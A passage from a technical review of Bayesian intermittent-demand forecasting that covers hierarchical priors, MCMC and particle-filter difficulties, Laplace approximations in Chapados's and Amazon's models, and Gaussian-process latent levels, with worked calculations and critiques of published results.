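The prior on the dispersion parameter *c* also affects the forecast. The notebook's negative binomial has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/*c*, and approaches a Poisson only as *c* becomes very large. A half-normal prior with scale 1 puts 95% of its probability on values of *c* below 1.96. The posterior mean of *c* is 1.96, although the simulated demand was Poisson. A prior that looks neutral therefore makes the forecast overdispersed, and few series contain enough large demands to correct it.

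Anyone adapting this code for stock control should also change how it forecasts, because the notebooks hold the level constant over the whole horizon instead of feeding simulated demands back into it. At α = 0.2 and a lead time of six periods, this leaves out more than half of the variance that the moving level implies. The Croston notebook also wrongly updates its level from the raw demand series instead of the sizes or intervals, so its estimates are not those of Croston's method.

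*Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) combines Croston's method with Bayesian inference to deal with items that stop selling. Croston's forecast stays constant through a run of zeros, while the hybrid's forecast declines hyperbolically, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

### Taking the prior from other items

If one series has too little information to estimate its own parameters, data from similar items may help. A hierarchical prior treats each item's parameters as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the items together. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (Chapados, 2014) applies this idea to supply-chain data, using an approximation instead of exact sampling.

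Yelland (2010), in *Bayesian forecasting of parts demand*, developed a hierarchical model for Sun Microsystems. Demand for computer parts rises after launch and falls as the product ages, so the model describes each part's life cycle with a parametric curve. The curve can anticipate a decline that a smoothed level would follow only after it had begun. Its priors pool the demand patterns of many parts, and Yelland reports calibrated forecasts even for new parts with little or no history.

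The simplest hierarchical model drops the smoothing parameter. Bai and Chu (2025), in *Taxonomy-Conditioned Hierarchical Bayesian TSB Models for Heterogeneous Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, keep the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai product of a sale probability and a mean size, but assume that neither changes over time. An item with *m* sales in *n* periods has a posterior mean sale probability of

(α₀ + m) / (α₀ + β₀ + n),

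where α₀ and β₀ are the parameters of a beta prior estimated from the whole group. Sizes are log-normal, and uncertainty about an item's mean log size adds a share of 1/(*m* + *k*) to their log variance. Here *k* is the variance within items divided by the variance between them. If *k* is 2, the addition is 50% for an item that has never sold, 20% after three sales and 5% after eighteen.

On 3,649 series from an online retailer, this model had the lowest squared error of the methods tested. But the test favours a constant level, because Bai and Chu fitted every model to the first third of each series and forecast the other two-thirds without updates. They also gave the ordinary Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method smoothing parameters of 0.5 and 0.45, so its single forecast depended mostly on the last few observations of that first third.

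### A level with its own shock

The models so far have no state uncertainty beyond what their parameters imply. Adding it requires a level that takes random steps of its own:

yₜ ~ Poisson(exp(xₜ))

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, with ηₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here *x* is the logarithm of the level, which keeps the level positive, and σ determines how fast the level moves. *Bayesian Analysis of Sales* fits a model of this type in NumPyro and adds effects for price, weekday and time of year. A negative binomial can replace the Poisson without changing the argument below.

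If demand were normal around *x*, a normal prior would give a normal posterior, because multiplying two normal densities gives another one. With Poisson demand, the density of *x* after observing *y* is proportional to

exp(−(x − m)²/(2v)) × exp(yx − eˣ),

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance before the observation. The eˣ term is not quadratic, so the result is not normal, and no formula gives the constant that makes it integrate to one. Each later month spreads this distribution out and multiplies it by another factor of the same kind. After 60 months, the likelihood of a single value of σ is an integral over 60 unknown levels.

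MCMC avoids the integral by sampling every level as another unknown. The smoothing model had three unknowns however long the history was, but this model has more than 60 after five years and gains one more each month. A hurdle model with separate states for occurrence and size has twice as many.

Sparse counts also provide little information about these unknowns. A month of Poisson demand with mean λ is about as informative about *x* as a normal measurement with variance 1/λ. For an item that sells 0.1 units a month, that variance is 10, so one month's demand could be consistent with levels that differ by a factor of 20 or more. If σ is 0.1, the variance of a monthly step is only 0.01. The estimate of each level therefore depends far more on the neighbouring levels than on that month's demand.

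### Why the chain moves slowly

This dependence makes σ hard to sample. A common scheme alternates between drawing the levels for a given σ and drawing σ for the given levels. If σ is currently small, all 60 steps between levels come out small, so the next draw of σ is almost always small too. When the data are weak, one cycle typically changes σ² by a factor of about e^√(4/60), or 1.3.

A sparse series may be compatible with any σ from 0.02 to 0.5, a range of 625 to 1 in σ². The chain could cross this range in 25 typical changes if they all went in the same direction, but they go up and down at random, so it needs about 25², or roughly 600, cycles. A run of 5,000 cycles therefore crosses the range about eight times and gives only a rough estimate of σ. By contrast, the 8,000 draws for the zero-inflated notebook, which has no level shock, had an effective sample size above 4,300 for every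 parameter.

Changing the unknowns helps. Write the path as

xₜ = x₀ + σ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ),

where each *z* is a standard normal variable, and sample the *z*s instead of the levels. Before any data arrive, σ and the *z*s are independent, so a change in σ stretches or shrinks the whole path at once. Statisticians call this a non-centred parameterisation.

The reparameterisation works best when the data are weak. The original form is better for an item that sells steadily, because demand then determines the levels quite precisely, and every change in σ forces all the *z*s to change to compensate. Neither form suits the whole history of a part that sold well for a year and then not at all for two years. NumPyro's documentation notes that hierarchical models can have shapes that are awkward to sample from, and its forecasting example learns from the data how much to reparameterise.

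Whichever parameterisation is used, a long run of zeros sets no lower limit on the level. The probability of no sales in 24 months is 79% at a constant level of 0.01 units a month and 98% at 0.001. Lowering the level further barely changes the fit, so *x* can drift far down, and only the priors on σ and x₀ restrain it. The sampler then spends much of its time in a long, nearly flat tail. Demand is close to zero throughout this tail, so the tail hardly affects next month's upper quantile, but it does affect how quickly the forecast recovers after a new sale.

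### Adding unknowns to make sampling easier

Another remedy is data augmentation, which adds unknowns that simplify the rest of the model. For sale probabilities and negative binomial counts, adding Pólya-gamma variables gives the likelihood a normal form, conditional on their values. The sampler can then alternate between drawing the whole path of levels in one step and updating the added variables. *Dynamic Spatio-temporal Zero-inflated Poisson Models for Predicting Capelin Distribution* (2021) uses this method for fish counts, after replacing the Poisson with a negative binomial that closely resembles it.

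*Zero-inflated stochastic volatility model for disaggregated inflation data with exact zeros* (2024) also uses data augmentation to draw all its states jointly, for a probability of zero that changes over time. The paper contrasts this approach with Berry and West's updating, which is fast but approximate, whereas data augmentation becomes exact as the number of draws grows. σ still depends on the levels when they are drawn jointly, so the chain can mix slowly even when each cycle is efficient.

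Demand itself can also be the added unknown. *Bayesian forecasting of demand time-series data with zero values* (2014) models the observed series as arising from an unconstrained latent demand. It forecasts the latent demand using exponential smoothing with a trend and seasonality, then derives the forecast of actual demand from that. The examples include tourism and book sales.

*Bayesian forecasting of zero-inflated time-series of counts* (Aktekin, Soyer and Zhang, 2026) adds excess zeros to the gamma-Poisson model with a moving level and extends the model to several series at once. In a zero-inflated Poisson model, there is some probability that a month has no demand whatever the level, and otherwise demand is Poisson and may still be zero. Zeros can therefore come from either part of the model, whereas in a hurdle model they all come from the occurrence part.

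A zero carries information about the level only if it came from the Poisson part. In month 4 of the earlier Harvey-Fernandes table, the level had a Gamma(1.80, 2.44) distribution, with a mean of 0.74 and a 54% chance of no sale. If half of all months have no demand for other reasons, the probability that the zero in month 4 came from the Poisson part is 0.5 × 0.54/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54), or 35%. If it did, the usual update adds 1 to the second parameter and lowers the mean to 0.52. Otherwise the mean stays at 0.74. The weighted average is 0.66, so a zero lowers the forecast of the Poisson part much less than in the original model.

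If the source of every zero were known, the gamma update would remain exact. But with discounting, the result depends on which months had which kind of zero, and 40 zeros can be labelled in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways. Data augmentation samples the labels instead of listing every combination. Aktekin and his co-authors combine closed-form updating, which is available under certain conditions, with MCMC and data augmentation. They designed the methods for sequential use and compare the forecasts with those of benchmark models on simulated data and on demand for consumer goods.

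### Particle filters

A chain has to start again, or at least run for longer, whenever a new month of data arrives. A particle filter updates the previous month's result instead. It represents the posterior by a large set of possible levels, called particles, and each month it:

1. moves every particle by a random step,
2. weights it by the probability of the observed demand at that level,
3. draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

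Long runs of zeros are difficult for this method as well. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 particles are near 0.05 and ten are near 1. Each month without a sale multiplies the ratio of high to low particles by 0.39 on average, so five more zeros would probably eliminate all ten unless random steps create new ones. A demand of four units is about 62,000 times as likely at a level of 1 as at 0.05. If the ten high particles are still present when it arrives, they receive 99.8% of the weight, and the new set consists almost entirely of copies of ten values. If they have been eliminated, no particle is at a suitable level. Using the new demand to decide where to move the particles reduces the problem but requires more computation per step.

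Fixed parameters such as σ are also difficult to sample because they take no random steps, so each resampling can only remove values, and eventually one value remains. Running a complete filter for every value that an MCMC chain proposes solves this, but 10,000 proposals with 1,000 particles over 60 months require 600 million particle moves for one item. Yang, Cavanaugh and Zamba (2015) instead estimate the parameters of a zero-inflated negative binomial state-space model by maximum likelihood, using particles to approximate the integrals over the states. Their forecasts can therefore include state uncertainty, but the parameters are still plug-in estimates.

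### The cost for 100 million series

A chain that sells 100,000 items in each of 1,000 stores has 100 million series. At one second per series, a forecasting round takes about 1,157 processor-days. A thousand processors would need 28 hours, which is too slow for daily forecasts but manageable for weekly ones. At ten seconds per series, even a weekly round would need about 1,700 processors running continuously.

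One second is a short time for MCMC. The Croston and zero-inflated notebooks run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up iterations and 2,000 draws. If each iteration evaluates the likelihood seven times, fitting a 60-month series takes 6.7 million steps of the recursion, compared with 60 for the Harvey-Fernandes model with its discount factor fixed.

For the smoothing model without a level shock, a forecaster can save most of this work by calculating the posterior on a grid. Twenty values of α and ten each of μ₁ and *b* give 2,000 combinations and 120,000 steps, less than 2% of the steps MCMC needs. There is also no chain to check for convergence. A grid becomes impractical when every month has its own unknown level, because ten values for each of 60 levels give 10⁶⁰ combinations.

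Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by optimisation, is also faster than MCMC. *Hacking the TSB Model for Intermediate Time Series* fits 1,000 simulated series of 50 periods together in 10.9 seconds, using 13.9 seconds of processor time. At that rate, 100 million series would take about 16 processor-days. But the paper's model has normal noise and no shock in the level, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem.

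Besides taking processor time, sampling requires someone to check whether the chains have converged. If they don't converge for one series in a thousand, the retailer has 100,000 doubtful forecasts in every round and needs an automatic fallback for them.

Sampling is much more practical for spare parts. A company that forecasts demand for 50,000 parts each month could spend ten seconds on each part and finish in a little over two hours on 64 processors. For such a company, choosing sensible priors and maintaining the code are larger obstacles than computing time.

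### Software and documented use

A forecaster who wants full Bayesian inference for intermittent demand mostly has to adapt example code. The NumPyro notebooks cover Croston's method and several versions of the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method, and a 2024 talk at PyData Amsterdam described how to build similar models in PyMC, another Python tool. One of the notebooks includes a useful extension for retailers, in which a period without sales does not lower the estimated probability of a sale if the item was out of stock.

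Existing packages address related problems. The R package in *Zero-Inflated Models for Count Time Series with Excess Zeros* includes the model of Yang and his co-authors but does not estimate its parameters with Bayesian methods. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) provides Rlgt, an R package with Bayesian exponential smoothing for fast-growing series, not counts. It offers a general-purpose sampler and a specialised one about ten times as fast. Smyl and colleagues suggest that Bayesian exponential smoothing has not spread because it is slow and complicated to program, and because there is little ready-made software. The 2026 package *fable.intermittent* makes the closed-form models easier to use.

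*Forecasting demand count series in retail* (Flores, 2021) gives the clearest account of a firm using Bayesian state-space models for intermittent demand. The model forecasts sales for a large retailer with stores in four countries and thousands of products in each store. Like Berry and West's model, it treats occurrence and size separately, but it uses a negative binomial for sizes. The forecasts go into the retailer's inventory system, which can use the simulated paths to estimate the chance that an item runs out.

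Flores uses discount factors and fast approximate updating instead of MCMC. The model fixes the size parameter of the negative binomial using the first observations. An automatic routine changes the discount factors when demand behaves unusually, but the forecasts still treat the chosen factors as known.

Other documented uses involve less sparse data. *A Bayesian Model for Sales Forecasting at Sun Microsystems* describes a system that Sun deployed to combine managers' judgement with statistical forecasts of product sales. *Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts* (Guha, Jang and Tambalotti) describes a Bayesian state-space framework in production at Amazon that forecasts aggregates, which are rarely zero. Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert (2016) forecast demand for individual items at a large online retailer, but replaced sampling with a faster approximation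 (*Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories*).

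## Normal approximations for large retail inventories

The main alternative to sampling for large retail inventories is the Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior with a normal distribution centred at the posterior's highest point. Two systems applied it to intermittent demand. Nicolas Chapados, then at ApSTAT Technologies, published the first in 2014, and a team at Amazon described the second in 2016 and extended it in 2017.

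### A normal curve at the peak

Finding the peak of a posterior by optimisation takes far less computation than drawing thousands of samples. The variance of the normal approximation is −1 divided by the second derivative of the log posterior at the peak, so a sharp peak gives a narrow distribution.

Let *x* be the logarithm of a part's monthly demand level. Suppose its prior is normal with mean log 0.5 and variance 1, and a month passes without a sale. With Poisson demand, the log posterior is, up to a constant,

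−(x − log 0.5)²/2 − eˣ.

It peaks at *x* = −1.045, where the second derivative is −1.35, so the approximate variance is 0.74.

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of *x* | −1.14 | −1.04 |
| Variance of *x* | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mean of the level eˣ | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Variance of the level eˣ | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The normal approximation agrees well with the exact posterior on the log scale. But the exact posterior has a shorter upper tail, because a high level of demand would probably have produced a sale. Converting back to units magnifies this difference, so the approximation overstates the mean level by 14% and its variance by 80%. Sales bring the posterior closer to a normal shape, so the approximation is least accurate for the slowest-selling items.

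### Chapados's model

In the model of Chapados, demand is negative binomial with mean *m* = exp(ηₜ) and variance *m* + *m*²/ν, where ν is the size parameter. The log mean η follows

ηₜ = μ + φ(ηₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ, with εₜ ~ Normal(0, 1/τ).

The level receives a shock each period but also reverts towards a long-run value μ. With φ = 0.9, half of any deviation disappears in about seven periods. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of η eventually settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.81), or 0.21. Without this reversion, it would grow by 0.04 every period and reach 0.96 after 24 periods. Chapados argues that demand should eventually return to a constant level after temporary disturbances. That assumption is more plausible for a steadily stocked retail item than for a part that is becoming obsolete.

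Seasonal effects and promotions add to η, so they multiply expected demand. Zero inflation with a fixed probability allows for events such as stock-outs.

### A matrix that is mostly zeros

A series of 60 periods has 60 unknown levels, and their joint normal distribution generally needs a 60 × 60 covariance matrix with no zeros. The inverse of that matrix, the precision matrix, is mostly zeros. An entry is zero if the two levels it relates are independent once all the other levels are known. Here each level depends directly only on its two neighbours, so 178 of the 3,600 entries are non-zero, all on the diagonal or right beside it. Including the unknown long-run value μ adds one full row and column.

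The matrix keeps this pattern when the data are added, because each demand depends on only one level and therefore changes only one diagonal entry. Solving equations with such a matrix takes time proportional to the length of the series, whereas a full matrix takes time proportional to the cube of that length. For a group of items, the matrix has one such block per item, and only the shared parameters link the blocks.

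Chapados compared the Laplace approximation with MCMC on one series. The posteriors looked similar, though the approximation slightly understated the variance of future log levels. The approximation took a few seconds, and MCMC took about 30 times as long.

A likely reason is that Chapados maximises the joint density of the levels and the parameters, including τ. If the level never moves, the density of its path is proportional to τ^(T/2), where *T* is the number of periods, which pulls the peak towards a level that hardly moves. Suppose demand is uninformative, *T* is 60, and τ has a gamma prior with shape 7 and scale 14, values within the ranges the paper allows. The prior mean of τ is 98, which corresponds to shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The joint peak is at τ = 14 × (7 − 1 + 30) = 504, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.045.

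### Scores on bug spray, glue sticks and spare parts

The study used three data sets: weekly sales of a bug spray at 24 US stores, weekly sales of a glue stick at 2,033 US stores, and monthly demand for 3,055 spare parts from a European IT firm. Only the glue-stick series are mostly intermittent without being lumpy (90% of them), while 67% of the spare-parts series are lumpy. Chapados refitted the models after each new observation and scored them by negative log-likelihood (minus the log score), so lower is better. Croston's method and simple smoothing forecast only a mean, so their scores in the table use a Poisson distribution with that mean.

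| Model | Bug spray, 1 week | Bug spray, 8 weeks | Glue stick, 1 week | Glue stick, 8 weeks | Parts, 1 month | Parts, 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 2.46 | 2.83 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Simple smoothing | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Damped negative binomial (Snyder and others) | 2.29 | 2.38 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 8.8 | 38.2 |
| Chapados, Laplace | 2.25 | 2.38 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
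| Chapados, MCMC | 2.29 | 2.60 | 0.835 | 0.829 | – | – |

These versions leave out seasonality. Adding it improved the bug-spray score at eight weeks from 2.38 to 2.27.

For glue sticks one week ahead, the new model gave actual sales, on geometric average, about 4% more probability than the damped negative binomial did. For spare parts, it gave them about 100 times as much. Most of the spare-parts gap probably comes from a few demands to which the damped negative binomial gave almost no probability, since the two models' squared errors differ by less than 0.1%.

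The MCMC version should be closer to the exact posterior, yet it scored worse on bug spray. Either the narrower Laplace forecasts happened to suit these 24 series, or the two versions computed forecasts from the posterior differently.

### An average is not a sum

The last step of the calculation contains an error that affects the forecast's spread. Future demand is negative binomial for any given log mean, but the log mean is uncertain, so the forecast should average many negative binomial distributions. Chapados instead uses a single negative binomial with the average mean and the same size ν. The justification given is a rule that a sum of independent negative binomial variables is also negative binomial, with a mean equal to the sum of their means.

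Averaging distributions does not give the distribution of a sum, because the average describes a single draw from one distribution picked at random, while a sum adds one draw from each. The paper also misstates the rule for adding negative binomial variables. Two independent negative binomial variables with mean *m* and size ν have a negative binomial sum with mean 2*m* and size 2ν, not ν. If the means differ but the sizes are equal, the sum is not negative binomial.

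Let *m* now be the average of exp(η) over its posterior and *V* its variance. The law of total variance gives

correct variance = m + m²/ν + V(1 + 1/ν),

but the single negative binomial has only the first two terms. The shortcut therefore drops *V*(1 + 1/ν). When ν is very large, demand is Poisson for a given level. If η is then standard normal, *m* is 1.65 and *V* is 4.67, so the correct variance is 6.3 and the shortcut gives 1.65. The chance of no sale is 38%, but the shortcut gives 19%. The chance of six or more units is 5.9%, but the shortcut gives 0.7%.

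The next table shows how much of the variance the shortcut loses for less extreme uncertainty, with ν = 1.

| Variance of the log mean | Share lost, mean demand 0.5 | Share lost, mean demand 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 52% |
| 1 | 53% | 74% |

For the same uncertainty about the log mean, fast sellers lose more, although their levels are usually better known.

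The conference version contains this step, and the proceedings page for Chapados lists no correction. The result is a plug-in forecast, except that the posterior variance of η still raises the forecast mean, because *m* equals exp(mean of η + half its variance). If the published scores for the Laplace version use this formula, its advantage must come mostly from other features, such as the extra zeros, the mean reversion and the priors on parameters. A simple fix is to draw η from its normal posterior, then draw demand given η, and repeat. For lead-time demand, each draw should be a whole path of levels.

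### Amazon's three-stage model

Amazon's forecasters drew paths in this way. Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, describe a system that processed several hundred thousand items, with forecasts from one week to several months ahead. Their model splits daily demand into three stages:

1. Demand is zero with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u₀)).
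2. If it is not zero, it is one unit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u₁)).
3. If it is neither, it is two units plus a Poisson draw with a mean that depends on u₂.

For example, if u₀ is 1.5, u₁ is 0.5 and the Poisson mean is 2, the chances of zero, one, and two or more units are 82%, 11% and 7%. Mean demand is 0.39 units, and 0.28 of that comes from days with at least two.

Each *u* is the sum of a latent level and the effects of known features such as holidays, price changes and the day of the week. The level takes normally distributed random steps, so the state remains uncertain however long the history is. The 2017 version also allows a trend and seasonal patterns that drift over time.

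As in the model of Berry and West, a day without a sale provides no observation of the size of demand, which the second and third stages model here. For an item that sells on 5% of days, 300 days of history provide only 15 observations for the second stage and even fewer for the third. If a stage has fewer than seven observations, the system uses fixed default values for its parameters instead of estimating them.

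The model treats days out of stock in the same way. Items in Amazon's data were in stock only 71 to 73% of the time, and a forecaster who reads zero sales during the rest of the time as lack of demand will order too little. When an item was in stock for part of a day, the model raises that day's likelihood to the power of the fraction of the day in stock, so a day with the item in stock half the time counts half as much as a full day.

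### Newton's method as repeated smoothing

Amazon's system uses Newton's method to find the peak of the log posterior. It approximates the log posterior by a quadratic at the current guess, moves to the peak of that quadratic, and repeats. A quadratic log-likelihood is the same as that of a normal observation, so the system can replace each demand with an artificial normal measurement of the level.

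The single Poisson observation from the start of this section illustrates the calculation. If the current guess for the log level is *x*, a demand of *y* acts like a normal measurement of the log level with value *x* − 1 + *y*/eˣ and variance 1/eˣ. Starting from *x* = log 0.5 = −0.693, a demand of zero becomes a measurement of −1.693 with variance 2. The prior has variance 1, so it gets twice the weight of the measurement, and the guess moves to −1.026. One more step gives −1.045, which matches the posterior peak to three decimals.

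For a whole series, the algorithm is:

1. Start with a path of levels.
2. Replace each observed demand by an artificial measurement at the current path.
3. Find the best path for these measurements with a Kalman smoother.
4. Repeat until the path stops changing.

A Kalman smoother computes the exact posterior distribution of a moving level from normal measurements. A forward pass updates the mean and variance of the level one period at a time, and a backward pass revises earlier levels using later measurements. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of periods, whereas the time for a Newton step that ignored the order of the periods would grow with the cube of that number. Both the smoother and the sparse matrix in Chapados's model rely on each level depending directly only on its neighbours.

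A conference reviewer of the 2016 paper by Seeger and colleagues pointed out that statisticians already knew this method. The paper's main contribution was to make it run unattended on very large and irregular data.

### Why L-BFGS failed

Chapados searched for the peak with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from its most recent steps instead of calculating it. Seeger and colleagues tried L-BFGS for the levels of about 1,500 items, but it did not reach acceptable accuracy in a reasonable time. Newton's method converged reliably.

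The posterior's uneven curvature probably explains this. The unknowns are the starting level and the daily steps, and an early step shifts every later level while a late one shifts only a few. With 300 days of Poisson demand at about five units a day and steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the log level, the posterior is about 1,800 times as curved in its steepest direction as in its flattest. L-BFGS has to estimate this curvature across 300 dimensions from a handful of recent iterations, while Newton's method uses the exact curvature.

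An inaccurate peak also disrupts the search for the model's parameters, such as the size of the random steps. Each trial set of parameters needs a new peak, and the formula for improving the parameters holds only at that peak. Seeger and colleagues do use L-BFGS for the parameter search, which has far fewer unknowns than the search for the peak.

They did not have Chapados's code, so the test shows only that L-BFGS failed on their model and data. Chapados's series had 48 to 79 periods, compared with about 300 days for the average Amazon item. They expected his search to be even harder because his likelihood is not log-concave, so the posterior may have several peaks. They blame both the zero inflation and the negative binomial. They are right about zero inflation, but with a fixed size ν, the negative binomial log-likelihood is

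yη − (ν + y) log(ν + e^η) + constant,

which is concave in η.

The link between the latent function *u* and the Poisson mean caused a separate problem. With an exponential link, forecasts became far too large around holidays. The softer link log(1 + eᵘ) grows only linearly, but it has almost no curvature at high values. If several large demands push *u* up to 25 and a day without sales follows, the artificial measurement for that day has a variance of about e²⁵, or 70 billion, and rounding errors make the calculation fail. The team added a small quadratic term to the link, which keeps that variance near 50.

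### Uncertain levels, fixed parameters

Once the peak is known, the Laplace approximation integrates over all possible level paths to give an approximate likelihood for the parameters. The system then maximises this likelihood, with a penalty that pulls each item's parameters towards common values. Because the system averages over the levels before choosing the step size, it avoids the joint peak that favours an almost constant level in Chapados's approach.

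To forecast, the system draws the latest level from its normal posterior, draws the level's future steps, and then draws demand for each day. Each simulated path therefore carries its own error in the current level through the whole lead time. All paths use the same parameters, so the method is Bayesian only about the levels.

The omission matters most over long horizons. Ninety days ahead, random steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 add 0.04 to the variance of *u*, while steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 add 0.9. A few dozen sales of an item may be compatible with both values, but the forecast uses only one. An appendix to the 2017 paper shows how to put a posterior on the feature effects as well, but the step size would still be a point estimate.

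### Results on fast and slow items

Seeger and colleagues tested the system on car parts and on two sets of Amazon sales. The smaller Amazon set has 39,700 fast- and medium-moving items, with no sales on 46% of days. The larger one adds slower items, for a total of 534,884, with no sales on 83% of days. They mainly compared the system with Snyder and his co-authors' damped negative binomial smoother, which fixes the level. The table gives the quantile loss for the 90% quantile of total demand, divided by the smoother's loss.

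| Model | Car parts, first 2 months | Smaller set, first 56 days | Smaller set, 84 days after a 21-day wait | Larger set, first 56 days | Larger set, 84 days after a 21-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal exponential smoothing | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Amazon's model without features | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Amazon's model with features | – | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

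The version without features is the most relevant here, because it uses the same sales history as the negative binomial smoother and adds uncertainty about the level. It did worse than the smoother in four of the five columns. The gains come from the features, which help most around Christmas. The comparison does not isolate the effect of state uncertainty, since the Amazon model also uses a Poisson distribution for large demands, which may be too narrow. Still, carrying the uncertainty forward was not enough here to beat a plug-in forecast with a more flexible distribution.

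Results on slow items were weaker than the combined figures suggest. Adding slower items reduced the full model's advantage over the negative binomial smoother in the first 56 days from 20% to 5%. If the model's loss on the original items stayed at 0.80 times the smoother's, its loss on the slower items alone must have been more than 0.95 times the smoother's. It would have been higher than the smoother's unless the slower items made up more than three-quarters of the smoother's total loss. Seeger and colleagues conclude that simpler methods are competitive on slow-moving items, and in the abstract of their 2016 paper they report better results only for fast- and medium-moving items.

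Speed was less of a problem. The median fitting time was 1.1 to 1.3 seconds per stage, and the slowest fit took 10.4 seconds. At about 3.7 seconds per item, fitting the larger set would take roughly an hour on the team's cluster of 150 four-core machines.

Amazon researchers soon moved on to neural networks trained on many items at once. In *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), the network's average quantile loss on weekly sales was 23% lower than the state-space system's on the smaller dataset and 15% lower on the larger one. The state-space model assumes that uncertainty grows steadily with the horizon, whereas the network learned that it rises before Christmas and falls afterwards.

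### Sharing a prior across items

Amazon's state-space system learned the level and feature effects separately for each item. Its developers considered this unsuitable for slow-moving items and items with a short history, which need information from other series. Chapados's model provides that information by drawing each item's long-run level, persistence, overdispersion and seasonal effects from distributions shared across a group of items.

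Chapados tested this in a smaller experiment, since the scores reported above come from fitting every series separately. The experiment used the full history for four of the 24 bug-spray stores and only four weeks for the other 20. Fitting all stores together reduced the relative squared error for those 20 from 7.69 to 4.13 and the absolute error from 2.13 to 1.75, because the model could estimate the seasonal pattern from the four complete series. The negative log-likelihood fell from 79.0 to 72.8. Both values are more than 30 times those in the main comparison, so unless the paper uses a different scale here, even the shared model assigned almost no probability to the actual sales.

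Salinas and colleagues doubt that such priors would work for Amazon's catalogue, where sales rates differ by several orders of magnitude even within a group. In Chapados's model, the standard deviation of the log level across items is at most 1. Suppose the typical item in a group sells one unit a week, but one item sells only one unit every 100 weeks. If demand is Poisson and the level is constant, the posterior for the slow item after 60 weeks without a sale peaks at 0.05 units a week, five times the true rate. A shared seasonal pattern avoids this difficulty because it can apply to items that sell at very different rates. Berry and West estimate such a pattern from total sales.

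Sharing also works without a Laplace approximation. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Dolgui and Pashkevich that draws the sale probabilities of slow-moving items from one beta distribution, fitted to all of them by maximum likelihood. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, combine this idea with a discount factor. An item's estimated sale probability is a weighted average of its own record and the group mean, and its own record gets the weight

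n/(n + s),

where *n* is the discounted number of periods and *s* is the number of periods the prior is worth. Without discounting, this weight approaches 1 as the history grows. With a discount factor of 0.95, *n* never exceeds 20. If *s* is also 20, the group mean keeps at least half the weight forever.

The method was tested on five data sets. For Royal Air Force spare parts, the median item's own record received 11% of the weight, compared with 42% for a set of automotive series and 93% for daily retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition. The shared prior helped more where items' own records received less weight. With only the last six months of history, it reduced quantile loss by about 12% for the Air Force parts and 5% for the automotive series, nearly all of it through better sale probabilities. With the full history, the reduction was about 1% for both. On the retail data,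 the prior made almost no difference or did slight harm, and on another set of car parts with full histories, switching it off improved the score by 2.2%.

Dividing items into finer groups helped very little. The gain was at most 0.6% on four of the data sets. On the fifth, the correct groups could have produced a gain of about 2%, but the method did not find those groups.

Bai and Chu also replaced their point estimates with a full posterior computed by MCMC, and the average score changed by less than 0.1%. However, they scored only single-period forecasts, where uncertainty about the sale probability makes no difference, and their faster method already allowed for uncertainty about the mean log size. The result is therefore weak evidence about totals over a long lead time.

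## Gaussian processes as the latent demand level

Chapados's model and Amazon's system describe how the demand level moves from one period to the next. A Gaussian process gives a joint distribution for the level at all times, past and future. Damato and colleagues (2025) applied Gaussian processes to intermittent demand because existing probabilistic models ignored uncertainty about the latent state. They built two versions, NegBinGP with negative binomial demand and TweedieGP with Tweedie-distributed demand.

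### A prior over whole demand curves

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions of time. The values of such a function *f* at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution. Damato and colleagues give it a constant mean *c* and a covariance that depends on how far apart two dates *s* and *t* are:

k(s, t) = σ² exp(−(s − t)²/(2ℓ²))

A covariance function is also called a kernel, and this one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The variance of *f* at any date is σ², and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the curve changes. If ℓ is six months, the correlation between two values of *f* is 0.99 when they are one month apart, 0.61 at six months and 0.14 at a year. Curves drawn from this prior are smooth and drift above and below *c* over several months.

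The models use the softplus function, log(1 + eᶠ), to turn *f*, which can be negative, into a positive demand level. Amazon's forecasters used the same link. Softplus turns −2 into 0.13, 0 into 0.69 and 3 into 3.05.

### Random steps as a kernel

A random-walk level with normal steps is also a Gaussian process. If the starting level is known and each step has variance τ², the covariance between the levels after *s* and *t* periods is τ² times the smaller of *s* and *t*, because the two levels share the steps up to the earlier date. Chapados's mean-reverting log level also has a kernel, in which the correlation is multiplied by φ for each period of separation. These state-space models and the new ones therefore treat uncertainty about the level in the same way, but they differ in the kernel, the demand distribution and the approximation method.

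Many kernels can also be converted into state-space models. *State Space Gaussian Processes with Non-Gaussian Likelihood* (Nickisch, Solin and Grigorievskiy, 2018) lists kernels for which the conversion is exact, including the random walk and the Matérn family, which allows smoother curves. An exact conversion needs a finite set of numbers that contains all the information the curve's past gives about its future. For a random walk, the current level is enough. A smoother Matérn curve also needs its current slope and perhaps further derivatives. An RBF curve has infinitely many derivatives, and each adds information about its future, so its state-space form is only approximate.

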